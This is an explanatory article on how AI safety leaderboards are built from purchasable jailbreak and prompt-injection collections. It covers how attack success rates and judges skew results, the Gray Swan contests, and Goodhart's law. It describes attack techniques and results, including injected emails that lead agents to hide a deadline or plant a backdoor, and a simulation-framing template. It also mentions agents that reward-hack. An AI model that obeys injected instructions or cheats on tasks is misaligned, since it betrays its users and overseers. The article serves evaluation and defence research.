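# Safety rankings built from attack collections that AI labs can buy and train on

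## Attack collections, red teaming and how models are scored

A safety ranking orders AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents, by how well they resist attempts to make them misbehave. The attacks used to test them usually come from an attack collection, which stores attack inputs and records which models each one broke. Some companies build these collections, supply them to AI labs, and also rank those labs' models. The value of a model's rank depends on how the compilers calculate its score.

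### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means attacking a model to find what makes it misbehave. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. For example, a furniture shop about to launch a chatbot might pay a few testers to try to get it to promise a free sofa.

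A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Suppose an AI homework tutor is instructed never to give finished answers. If a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud, and the tutor writes it, the pupil has jailbroken the tutor. Real tests use more serious requests, such as requests for help with malware or fraud.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can take actions with software tools) will read, instead of talking to the model directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check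 for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, marking an email about a critical deadline as read and leaving it out of the summary. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but NIST points out that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

### What a collection stores

A useful record needs at least the behaviour the attacker wanted, the text of the attack, the model it jailbroke and a verdict on the reply. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set up an open archive of such records, filed by attack method and target model. The record of one attack, which sought a phishing email, contains the request, a misuse category ("Privacy"), the full attack prompt, the model's reply, the number of queries used and a field marking the attempt as a successful jailbreak.

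### From attacks to a ranking

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran shows the usual steps. They first chose the bad behaviours: 41 scenarios in which an agent handles emails, code or web pages and an attacker wants it to do one specific harmful thing. Then came the attacks, about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. A judge, meaning a person or program that decides whether an attack worked, checked the results. In most scenarios a program looked at whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's visible answer kept the attack hidden from the user. The team then worked out each model's attack success rate, or ASR, and sorted the models by it. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, give the common definition:

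ASR = successful attacks ÷ total attempts

Lower is better for the model. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, came out best at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worst at 8.5%.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test replays a fixed list of attacks against every model. It costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a simple version that first tries an injection exactly as it stands on a web page. If that fails, a second program rewrites the injection based on the agent's response, and the attack runs again in a reset test environment.

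A fixed attack collection can make a model look much safer than adaptive red teaming does. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with requests from a list of 7,826 harmful ones. Fixed disguises such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-play succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search, in which an attacking model grew and pruned a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0%.

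Tests of defences against prompt injection suggest the same. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for one small model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from a subset of 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable, which may explain some of the gap.

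### What the rate is a share of

Two testers who both report an "ASR" may not have measured the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to a medical trial, where nobody would accept that a new treatment is better because its two-year survival rate beats the old treatment's three-year rate. They argue that an ASR estimates an underlying probability, and that two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own accurately. They think many published comparisons fail one of these conditions or the other.

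The easiest mistake to make with attack success rates is to misread the denominator. Claude Opus 4.5 has three correct rates, each with a different denominator. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of all attempts, many of which were clumsy. The rate rose to 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 curated attacks, each of which had already broken at least one model. Counted by scenario, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37, or 35%.

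The change of denominator altered the order of the models as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but two others did worse on the curated attacks. It scored 45%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier, where a higher score is worse. Results on a curated set depend on which models its attacks first broke, and most of the attacks in this set came from breaking the weaker models.

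A similar question is whether refusing to reply at all should count as robustness, and the answer depends on what the reader wants to know. In Franco's tree-search test, Fable 5 looks clearly safer than Opus 4.8, but among the prompts each model answered, the rates were almost level, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

### How many tries

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of breaking a model on any one try, and that the tries are independent. The chance that it fails every time in 50 tries is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, about 0.36. So the chance of at least one break is about 64%. In general, for a chance *p* per try and *K* tries:

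P(at least one break) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

One tester could report 2% for this model and another 64%, with no disagreement about how the model behaves.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%, and the first method's inventors concluded that it was more effective. But the first method had drawn 392 replies for each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the second had drawn only one. With 392 replies, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

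They then ran their own test on two Llama 2 chat models, using 100 harmful requests and collecting 49 replies to each request under each of 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The share of single replies that succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. In a further test, they sent one of the models 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

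Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can greatly overestimate the success rate. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 86% after ten and practically 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. A likely reason is that some cases are easy to break and others almost never break. In the extreme case, if two requests in a hundred always break a model and the other ninety-eight never do, the rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after fifty. A test therefore has to measure resistance to repeated attempts directly, because it cannot be worked out from a single-attempt score.

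### Who decides what counts as a break

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects the scores. They ran eight jailbreak methods on three small models whose parameters anyone can download (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the replies in three ways. Keyword matching counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gave each reply a risk score. A larger language model followed written instructions to assess whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across the three models for some of the attacks.

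| Attack class | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional stories | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two of the judges and last under the third. The team looked at 50 of Vicuna's replies to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal phrase, but they also give no help. It is harder to say which judge was right about the other attacks, because the study had no independent human labels to check the judges against.

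The number of tries also affected the results. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional-story attack. The team then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the story attack five replies instead of one. After these changes, the story attack had an ASR of 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. In another experiment, the team sent Llama 2 the 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. On a single try, none had succeeded under any judge. After 100 tries, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the language model and about 42% by an informal reading by hand.

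These reversals concern attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues report none in the order of the models. Vicuna was the weakest under all three judges, but the team tested only three models and did not repeat the full experiment. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) covers 79 models. Its two judges gave them different absolute rates but much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is enough agreement to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to determine which model is third and which is fifth.

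A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still favour one if it makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems. Half of all attacks truly succeed against each, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless replies, that system's measured ASR averages 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the measured ASR averages 60%, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

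Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three human experts on 300 examples. Keyword matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best language model agreed 91% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Of 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, most of them produced under attack, human labellers found only 1,437 harmful. Other automated judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful replies from the harmless ones. The test was harder because it left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right, but the remaining cases are the ones that push an ASR up or down.

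Franco therefore used five judge models from five companies and counted a jailbreak only when four of them agreed. The share of the same 6,840 replies rated harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5% across the five judges.

Sometimes the requests themselves are flawed. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, models complied with 31% to 52% without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the set included questions such as how adult websites' subscriptions work. Of ten requests about political activity, they judged that only one would clearly break the developer's policy if a model answered it, but a model that gives useful answers to the other nine also loses marks.

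### The model's settings

Each leaderboard entry describes a model in a particular configuration. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but gave way 78.6% of the time when it operated a screen. Extra safeguards lowered the screen figure to 57.1%. Many models can also reason at length before they answer. Dziemian and colleagues turned this off for most of their 13 models but had it on for three. When they ran one model, Kimi K2, both ways on the curated attacks, it scored 30% with reasoning and 35% without, a small difference but enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked models.

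### One list, two uses

A careful tester can deal with most of this by fixing the denominator, the number of tries and the settings, and by checking the judge's decisions against people's. These steps don't help if the laboratory already has the attacks. When Chao and colleagues released their archive, they suggested that developers could use it for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Dziemian and colleagues give each participating laboratory the attack data on its own models to support research on robustness. Both uses are sensible, but once a model has been trained on the attacks used to test it, a lower ASR may mean that it resists attacks in general or only that it has learned the ones on the list.

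## Companies that collect attacks, sell them and rank models

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, collects attacks, sells them and ranks models. It pays people to break AI models in open contests and offers what it learns to the labs that build the models. It also uses attacks from the contests to test those labs' models for a public ranking, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Three other rankings, from PromptArmor, BB Arena and Artificial Analysis, work differently and are useful for comparison.

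Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded Gray Swan. The company helps labs including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. According to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, it also sells businesses automated attacks, red teaming and "runtime" security, which guards an AI system while it is in use, all based on threat intelligence from its contest platform. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* covers its latest funding round.

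### Where the attacks come from

The contest platform, the Arena, is a website where people compete for prize money by getting models to break their rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

Attacking models has become harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, participants broke some open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though clever participants could usually break them within about a day. The best attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Labs have since made their models much more robust, and the targets are now agents that browse, write code and use other software, so setting up an attack takes more technical skill. Fredrikson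 said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, and that Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community from shrinking. Losing skilled attackers would make its contests a weaker test of the models.

The newest contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people sent about 5.7 million messages, and that 157,308 of those messages, or 2.8%, broke a model. Only 1,179 people broke a model at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% of messages, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

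### The indirect prompt injection contest

The best-documented contest is the one Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, in which 464 participants made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Anthropic proposed the contest, and Gray Swan hosted it, built a benchmark from the results and wrote the paper. The sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and several frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. Prizes totaled $40,000.

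The team designed the scenarios with UK AISI and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Meta also helped to build the simulated environments, and Anthropic made suggestions about the contest's design. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), commented on the scoring and the scenarios. CAISI, which is part of NIST, regards such contests as a unique way to find out how secure AI systems are under attack.

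Nine of the paper's 31 authors worked at Gray Swan, five at the two government bodies and 17 at Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI. Those three developers each had at least one model in the contest. Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, had no author on the paper.

The site hid each model's identity behind a false name that differed between participants, so nobody could choose to go easy on a sponsor's model or hard on a rival's. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded.

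#### What the attackers had to do

The contest had three kinds of scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, healthcare, finance or running a smart home. In 15, it worked on a software project, and in eight, it operated a computer through its screen. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a comment in a file or an advertisement on a page. The harmful action was always close to what the agent was already doing. For instance, a coding agent fixing a bug might encounter injected text telling it to add a hidden way into the program.

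Participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact action that the agent had to take, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable an agent is to a single injection, and warn against reading them as rates for real deployments. They also asked vendors to turn off any separate filters that normally screen a model's inputs and outputs, so the scores describe the models alone. The same model might do better inside a finished product.

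Participants could see an agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. After the team removed duplicates, 67,634 submissions remained, of which 8,648 succeeded. These successes made up about 3.2% of all attempts, including those never submitted.

#### What the results looked like

Anthropic's three models did best, and its larger models did better than its smaller ones. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's models also had low rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 8.5%, in large part because attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen, compared with 8.9% when it used tools. Without the screen scenarios, it would still have come last, but by much less.

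Every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when using tools. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 1.1% of attempts when it operated a screen and 0.6% when it used tools. A single overall score hides such differences, which matter when choosing a model for a particular job.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the contest, models that scored higher on a hard science test tended to have lower ASRs (correlation −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that who trained a model, and how, mattered more than its general ability.

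Participants kept finding successful attacks on every model throughout the contest. The rate for each model was roughly steady, though for several it jumped for a while, possibly because someone had found a method that others could reuse.

#### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the contest, the team built a benchmark from the curated set of 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each model in each scenario. Participants had broken the weak models in every scenario, so those models filled most of their quotas. They broke Opus 4.5 so rarely that the set includes only 44 attacks against it.

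The team then ran the whole set against all 13 models and two others to measure transfer, or how often an attack found on one model also works on another. Transfer rates depended heavily on where an attack came from.

| Model the attacks first broke | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | at least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | above 10% | 12–69% |
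| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the strongest model also worked on many others, while attacks that broke a weak model rarely worked on stronger ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only if it exploits something basic about how models follow instructions. Simpler tricks work on weak models but not on stronger ones, which have been trained to resist them.

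Some of the evidence for this pattern is thin. The top row is based on 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. The team ran each attack only once per model, although many attacks failed when rerun on the model they had first broken.

Even so, the table matters for anyone who builds a ranking from an attack collection, because a collection gathered mostly from weak models will give all the strong models scores near zero and so cannot rank them. Few attacks separate the leading models from each other, and many of those were gathered from the leading models themselves.

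Opus 4.5 gave way to 2.5% of the curated attacks, or about 67. The set includes 44 attacks that had originally worked against Opus 4.5, and at least half of them worked again on the rerun, so they account for at least 22 of the 67, about a third. If Anthropic trained a successor that resisted those 44 attacks but was otherwise no safer, its attack success rate on this set could fall by about a third.

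The number of attacks in a collection also overstates their variety. The team looked for groups of successful attacks that differed by only a sentence or a few words and worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant and all presenting the agent's situation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer that trained its model to recognise this one template might stop dozens of attacks.

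#### Who received the attacks

Each partner lab receives the attack data on its own models and on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), but not the data on its rivals' closed models. OpenAI, for instance, gets the attacks that broke GPT-5 but not the 44 that broke Opus 4.5, even though nearly half or more of those 44 also worked on OpenAI's models. UK AISI and CAISI receive all the data.

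Dziemian and colleagues released much less to the public: the software for running the tests, which does not include the attack texts, and a separate set of 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. This keeps dangerous material out of circulation, but it also prevents anyone from using the published attacks to check how the leading closed models rank. Anyone can request an evaluation of a model on the full set.

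The team expected the set to become outdated quickly, because new attacks often defeat defences that scored perfectly against old ones. They said they would try to repeat the contest every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

### The October 2026 contest

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest on the same kind of attack. The $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the earlier amount, came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, a US developer of open-weight models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes this as the company's largest prize pool so far.

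New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. According to Kahn, the rules require a person to direct each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it should not. The attacks took place in simulated environments that the company and outside testers had first tried to escape.

At least three of the four sponsors also have models in rankings like these. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's models appear in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which opened six weeks later, and Meta had a model in the earlier injection contest. Reflection appears in PromptArmor's ranking.

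### What labs can buy

Labs also get attacks by paying Gray Swan for private work, which gives them a wider choice. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* lists the company's services for labs.

Gray Swan offers an automated attacker, a language model that it trains on the strategies people have used in the Arena and then adapts to the customer's rules and products. The tool measures how much effort it takes to make a model misbehave. It can also compare successive versions of a model during training, or one lab's model with its competitors'. It may matter more to what a ranking measures than any list of past attacks, because a lab with access to it can keep seeing new variants of Arena attacks without ever having the originals.

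Another service is private red teaming by the Arena's best performers. The lab receives reproducible transcripts, an assessment of how serious each failure is, and the raw data on the attempts. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for labs. Fredrikson told Kahn that vetted participants in these arenas sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models that have no guardrails.

The company openly tells safety teams that they need "a continuous stream of adversarial findings" to improve their filters and for post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how an already capable model behaves. Labs can also include these findings in the safety documents they publish with their models. A lab can therefore use the same supplier to make a model safer and to provide evidence of the improvement.

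Gray Swan offers to do some of the training itself for developers of open-weight models. It changes the model's parameters so that people who download the model will have a harder time removing the safety training.

Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* also advertises that the Arena rewards people for finding new attacks, so a customer's model is tested against some that nobody has published. A paying lab can therefore learn of an attack before the public does, and the disclosure terms determine how long others wait.

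### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its public ranking on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 reports, each on one model. In its press release, which IT Business Net (2026) carried under the title *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*, the company says it pays for these public evaluations itself, unlike the private ones it does for labs. It also says it keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

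The benchmarks fall into two groups. One group tests whether a model resists attacks. It includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection and others for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The other group tests for bad behaviour that needs no attacker. The reward-hacking benchmark, for example, measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. A lab that has trained on Arena attacks may have an advantage in the first group, but probably has little or none in the second.

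Gray Swan's chemical and biological weapons benchmarks each cover 54 models and report the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. Recent scores are low but not zero. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7% and 6.2%.

The tracker's attacks come from the Arena, which Gray Swan describes as the source of "the attacks we test with". Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. That should stop developers from picking them up by accident in web text or downloading them on purpose. But a lab can still hold attacks similar to the private ones, because labs also get attacks from the same contests. Whether that changes a score much depends on how well training against one attack protects a model from similar ones.

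NVIDIA worked with Gray Swan on 12 of the 17 benchmarks, which cover risks to businesses such as data leaks and biased answers. It also develops models that Gray Swan tests, including the one that was easiest to break in the November contest. On 2 December Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of that model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark.

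### PromptArmor's FrontierBreach

PromptArmor, an AI security company, also turns a collection of attacks into a ranking, but it generates its test cases automatically. Its researchers look for ways attackers could take over real AI products. Software then generalises those attacks and inserts them into tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work. For instance, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy in a task that contains hidden instructions to leak data or install ransomware.

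PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks 22 models and gives a 95% margin of error for each score, which many leaderboards omit. These are the six highest-ranked models and the lowest-ranked one.

| Rank | Model | ASR | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 | 0.2–4.6% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 | 1.4–7.2% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 | 3.8–11.4% |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 | 5.8–14.2% |
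| 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 | 5.8–14.2% |
| 6 | Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 | 10.1–20.3% |
| 22 | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 | 87.4–95.4% |

The ranges of the first three models overlap, so their order could be due to chance. The same is true of Argon, Astra and the two Claude models. The ranking is more reliable for models that are further apart. Carbon's range does not overlap with Fable 5.2's, and Grok 4.5 is clearly not near the top.

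The margins are wide because the test is small. All the percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would mean Carbon failed five times and Argon nine. PromptArmor appears to have run each case five times. Repeated runs of one case tend to give similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of separate cases. If PromptArmor did not account for this, the true uncertainty may be larger than the printed margins.

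With numbers this small, training on even a few attacks similar to the test cases could change the order of the top models. If Astra resisted seven of the 16 attacks that seem to have succeeded against it, it would tie with Argon.

Google's models lead this ranking, although Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the injection contest. The newer models may be much better. Gray Swan's curated attacks had already succeeded only 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, down from 45% against its predecessor. But the two tests also use different attacks, tasks and settings, and the rankings alone don't show how much of the change comes from better models and how much from different tests.

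### BB Arena

Unlike a safety ranking, BB Arena measures how good a model is at attacking, so a higher score means a more capable attacker. Each model works as an agent that tries to break into 100 deliberately vulnerable websites and web services without seeing their source code. To solve one, it must prove that it completed four steps, from the first break to the end of the attack. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* puts Claude Opus 5 first with 22 solved, ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each.

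Safety training can keep a model out of the ranking. BB Arena has tested 31 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and leaves out 11 because the model refused to take part in more than ten of the 100 tests.

The site also advertises practice targets for training AI models. BB Arena describes the 100 ranked targets as private ones "that models can't have trained on". If that is right, the practice targets are different from the ranked ones. They could still have the same kinds of flaw arranged in the same kinds of steps, and practising on them might give a model an advantage in the ranking.

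### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its own safety ranking on the same day as Gray Swan's. The index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with a fifth, which Artificial Analysis wrote to check whether a model still refuses harmful requests under common attack techniques. To score well, a model has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones on similar subjects. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out that a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. Refusing harmful requests counts for more in the final score than answering harmless ones, because the index deals only with harms that almost everyone condemns.

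For the index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers apply, and runs open-weight models itself without such filters. This reflects what a determined user could do with each model, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. But part of a closed model's lead may come from its developer's filters. The filters were off in Gray Swan's injection contest, so closed models did not have this advantage there.

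Artificial Analysis also developed a list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations. Some, including AI21, Inflection, NAVER and Reflection, build models, while others, including HiddenLayer, Scale and Gray Swan itself, sell security products or data to model developers. Artificial Analysis says these partners identified the harms the first version concentrates on.

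The list has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. Gray Swan's tracker divides its general risks into almost exactly the same five, and the 12 benchmarks Gray Swan made with NVIDIA cover them. The two rankings therefore use nearly the same categories of risk, though their tests differ. Similar results for a model are weaker evidence than they would be from two organisations that had chosen their risks separately.

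They differ most in how easily a developer can obtain the test. Gray Swan keeps its items private, while four of the five tests in the Artificial Analysis index are public. A developer may therefore be able to train on the public questions, or on close variants, without buying anything.

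## When a better score means a safer model and when it does not

When a lab trains its model on an attack collection and the model's attack success rate (ASR) falls, how much safer the model becomes depends on how well it resists other attacks and which attacks people later use against it.

### What makes a ranking a trainable target

A ranking is a trainable target for a lab if the lab can obtain training material that would lower its model's attack success rate (ASR) more on the test than on the attacks the test is meant to represent. The material may be the test's own attacks or similar ones. A ranking can be a trainable target for one lab but not for a rival that lacks access to such material. The lab's motive doesn't matter, because training on every attack it can find would change its score even if it gave no thought to its rank.

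To apply this definition, testers have to say what the test is meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues ask them to state which replies count as a jailbreak, which harmful goals attackers have and how common each one is, and what attackers know and can do. They find that jailbreak studies often skip this step. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model improved more on the test than outside it.

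Training can improve a model's resistance to:

- **known texts**, the exact attacks in the collection
- **unseen attacks of the same classes**, which use the same techniques with different wording or for different goals
- **new classes**, whose techniques do not appear in the collection.

A model might learn to resist one attack that hides a harmful request in a cipher but fail when the same cipher hides a different request. Or it might resist ciphers in general but still fail against a persuasive story. The line between a variant and a new class is partly a matter of judgement. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) counts a change of cipher as a variant of one strategy, but another tester might call it a new class and report a more impressive result.

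Any ASR is an average over these three kinds of attack:

ASR = *k* × *K* + *s* × *S* + *n* × *N*

Here *K*, *S* and *N* are the model's ASRs on known texts, on unseen attacks of the same classes, and on attacks of new classes. The shares of each kind are *k*, *s* and *n*, which add up to 1. The tester chooses these shares in a test, and attackers choose them in real use. A test that only replays the collection has *k* = 1.

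### An invented example with two labs

Suppose that Lab A and Lab B each have a model with an ASR of 20% on every kind of attack. Lab A buys an attack collection and trains on it. Lab B does not buy it, and trains its model broadly to recognise and resist manipulation. These are the invented results:

| Attacks in the test | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Known texts from the collection | 2% | 12% |
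| Unseen attacks of the same classes | 8% | 12% |
| New classes | 19% | 12% |

Lab A leads by 10 points in a ranking that reuses attacks from the collection. The ranking company might suspect that Lab A's model has only learned those texts, and switch to attacks of the same classes that it has never sold or shown to anyone. Lab A's lead shrinks to 4 points, but it still comes first. Testing with more hidden attacks of the same classes would make the scores more precise without changing the order.

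Lab B leads by 7 points on new classes of attack. If the company added new classes to its hidden test, Lab B would rank first overall only once those classes made up more than 36% of the attacks.

Lab A's model has improved, and the lab has not cheated. But the model's attack success rate (ASR) fell by 18 points on the attack texts it trained on, 12 points on unseen attacks of the same classes, and only one point on new classes of attack. Anyone who reads the 18-point fall as a general gain in safety will overestimate how much harder the model is to break.

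### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem long before AI labs did. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart explains how the law got its name. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted.

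At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and was surprised when people took it seriously. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about examination results, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers.

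*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a goal and its measure can fail. For a safety ranking, the goal is resistance to real attacks and the measure is attack success rate (ASR).

*Regressional* failure happens because every measure contains some error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are often good, but the tallest is rarely the best. In a ranking, picking the model with the lowest ASR also selects for luck. Suppose ten models all have a true ASR of 5%, and a company tests each with 210 independent attempts. The best of the ten will score about 2.8% on average, so it will look almost twice as safe as it is, even though no lab has trained on the attacks.

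*Extremal* failure happens when scores reach a range where the old relationship between score and safety no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop matching the damage. A fixed list of attacks may separate weak models from average ones well enough, but a model can score near zero without being resistant to attacks in general. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that ten models' low attack success rates on widely used public test sets depended largely on how openly the harmful requests were worded.

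*Causal* failure happens when someone intervenes and changes what drives the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills. Marks on two related tests may both go up, but a pupil's mark on one now predicts less about their mark on the other. Similarly, a model does well on an attack collection mainly because it resists attacks, but once labs train on the collection, a model may also do well because its developer had it.

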